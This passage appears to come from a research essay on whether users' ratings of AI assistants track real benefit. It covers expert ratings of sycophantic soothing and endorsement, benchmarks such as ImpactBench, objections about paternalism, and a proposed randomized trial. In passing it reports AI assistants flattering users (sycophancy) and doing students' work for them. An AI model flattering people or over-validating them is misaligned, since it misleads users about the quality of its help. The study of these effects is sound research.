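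The experts are not a perfect standard either. They agreed strongly with each other on soothing (κ = 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce) but much less on endorsement (κ = 0.40). Chi and colleagues also point out that endorsement can be right, for instance when someone really has been treated unfairly. The study shows that users overlook a behaviour, but not how much the behaviour matters, because nobody measured whether the friend's answers did any harm.

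*Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) found a similar gap in advice about abuse that involves phones, trackers or online accounts. Users' ratings did not differ significantly between answers that experts considered perfect and those they considered flawed. But experts considered only 22 answers perfect, so the study could have missed a modest difference.

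Experts sometimes favour the warmer assistant. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), experts preferred answers from language models to the top-voted advice on Reddit, and rated GPT-4o above GPT-5 on everything except sycophancy. The users who protested when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o may have been right about the quality of its advice, unless its warmth swayed the experts too. When experts and users disagree, publishing both ratings is more informative than averaging them, because an average would hide the cases that most need a closer look.

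### Benchmarks of long-term interests

Expert judgement is too slow and costly for every new model, so researchers have begun to turn it into automated tests. The most extensive so far is *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026). It has 809 criteria, each describing a good behaviour an assistant should show or a harmful one it should avoid. A language model plays a teenager or an adult for up to six turns, and another model judges the conversation.

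Across ten models and 48,540 conversations, the assistants showed the good behaviours 68.7% of the time and avoided the harmful ones 53.1% of the time. They did worst on learning, where the figures were 45.9% and 16.3%, often because they did the work for the student. The simulated users had instructions to push the assistants into failing, so these figures are not estimates of everyday behaviour.

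The criteria come from 26 existing or newly submitted benchmarks. Researchers and organisations proposed them, a language model drafted the wording, and the project's own experts revised it. Members of the public can propose criteria too, but the people whose interests are at stake did not choose the current set. Two of the ten models tested also helped run the test. GPT-5.6 Luna judged every conversation, including its own, and Claude Sonnet 5 played the users. Expert reviewers agreed with the automated judge in 83.3% of the cases they checked.

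GoalPref-Bench, introduced in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026), uses 250 scenarios in which what someone wants now conflicts with a long-term goal. GPT-4o wrote the scenarios and labelled the long-term goal as the person's genuine aim. Each scenario therefore has a clear correct answer, but real people often haven't decided which of their wishes matters more.

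A good score on either benchmark shows that an assistant behaves in ways that experts, or a language model, expect to be beneficial, but neither benchmark measures the effects on people. *Positive Alignment* (2026) suggests measuring immediate changes in people's sense of autonomy, competence and connection to others as possible predictors of later well-being. Researchers would have to check those predictions against later outcomes, as they would with ratings.

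### The objection of paternalism

With any of these methods, a response can score badly even though the user was satisfied with it. In one ImpactBench scenario, a learner can't choose between a design course and a programming course and presses the assistant to decide. The assistant passes only if it invites the learner to weigh up the options. But the learner may have done that for weeks and now want a straight opinion. A company needs a better reason to withhold that opinion than the experts' preference for reflection.

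A researcher is most justified in counting an interaction as a failure when the assistant failed by the user's own standard. If a customer asked for an 8K television and got something else, counting the sale as a failure doesn't overrule her values. It is harder to justify marking an assistant down for comforting someone who wanted comfort, on the grounds that being challenged would have done them more good.

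Asking the same person later avoids some of this problem, but the later judgement isn't necessarily more accurate. If the woman in Leeds leaves her job and her new employer goes bankrupt, she may condemn advice that was sensible when she got it. People can also adapt to a bad result or defend a choice because they made it. The assistant may also have changed their standards, so someone who has come to rely on it for every decision may sincerely approve of that reliance. Reading the conversations would rarely settle the matter because, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge, conversations usually don't directly reveal people's own values.

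A later judgement deserves more weight when the person has learned something relevant and the assistant hasn't changed what they want. Both were true of the shoppers who discovered what they had bought. In other cases, a company could ask people beforehand what they want from the help. A student could say whether they wanted to finish the essay or learn to write one, and the company could judge the assistant against that goal. Some people will later regret their goals, but they will have chosen those goals themselves.

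### A study to test all three claims

A single study could test whether ratings track usefulness across assistants, conversations and design changes. Suppose researchers recruit 7,000 adults and randomly assign 500 to each of 12 assistants, ranging from small, old models to the best available. The remaining 1,000 can use anything except AI.

For each person with an assistant, the researchers also switch eight features on or off at random. Four affect the assistant's manner: praise, warmth, agreement and longer answers. The other four affect its help: asking for missing information, checking its work, giving hints before solutions and admitting doubt. Each feature would be on for about 3,000 people and off for about 3,000 others.

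Each participant has eight sessions over four weeks. Four are spreadsheet problems, the same for everyone but in random order. Two are short lessons, and two are about real decisions of their own. Before discussing a decision, participants write down what a good result would be.

People with an assistant rate it on the three sliders after each session, except for a random quarter of the sessions before the last. Those sessions are left unrated to test whether giving a rating affects what people say later. In the last session, people also choose between their assistant's answer and another assistant's answer to the same request.

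The researchers use hidden tests to mark the spreadsheets and record how long each spreadsheet took. A week after each lesson, participants take a test without AI. They also complete questionnaires on well-being and loneliness before the first session and at each follow-up.

One and three months after the last session, participants say what they decided, whether the result met the standard they wrote down, whether they still accept that standard, and whether they would do the same again. The group without AI answers the same questions.

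| Claim | Comparison | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Assistants | Each assistant's average rating and average outcomes | Users of better-rated assistants do better |
| Conversations | The same person's sessions of one type, allowing for difficulty | People do better in the sessions they rate higher |
| Design changes | Each feature's effects on ratings and on outcomes | Features that raise ratings also improve outcomes |

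The study would have about an 80% chance of detecting a feature that changed an outcome by 0.07 standard deviations. It would be less sensitive to differences between assistants, because with only 12 assistants, the correlation between ratings and outcomes would have to exceed about 0.58 to be statistically significant. By testing eight features, the study could show, for example, that praise raises ratings and lowers test scores, but eight are too few to establish a general rule about design changes.

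Participants in the month-long UK trial earned £12 an hour. At that rate, six hours from each person would cost about £500,000. Some of the assistants would be out of date before the last follow-up. Results about features such as praise would probably stay relevant for longer, since developers can add those features to any model.
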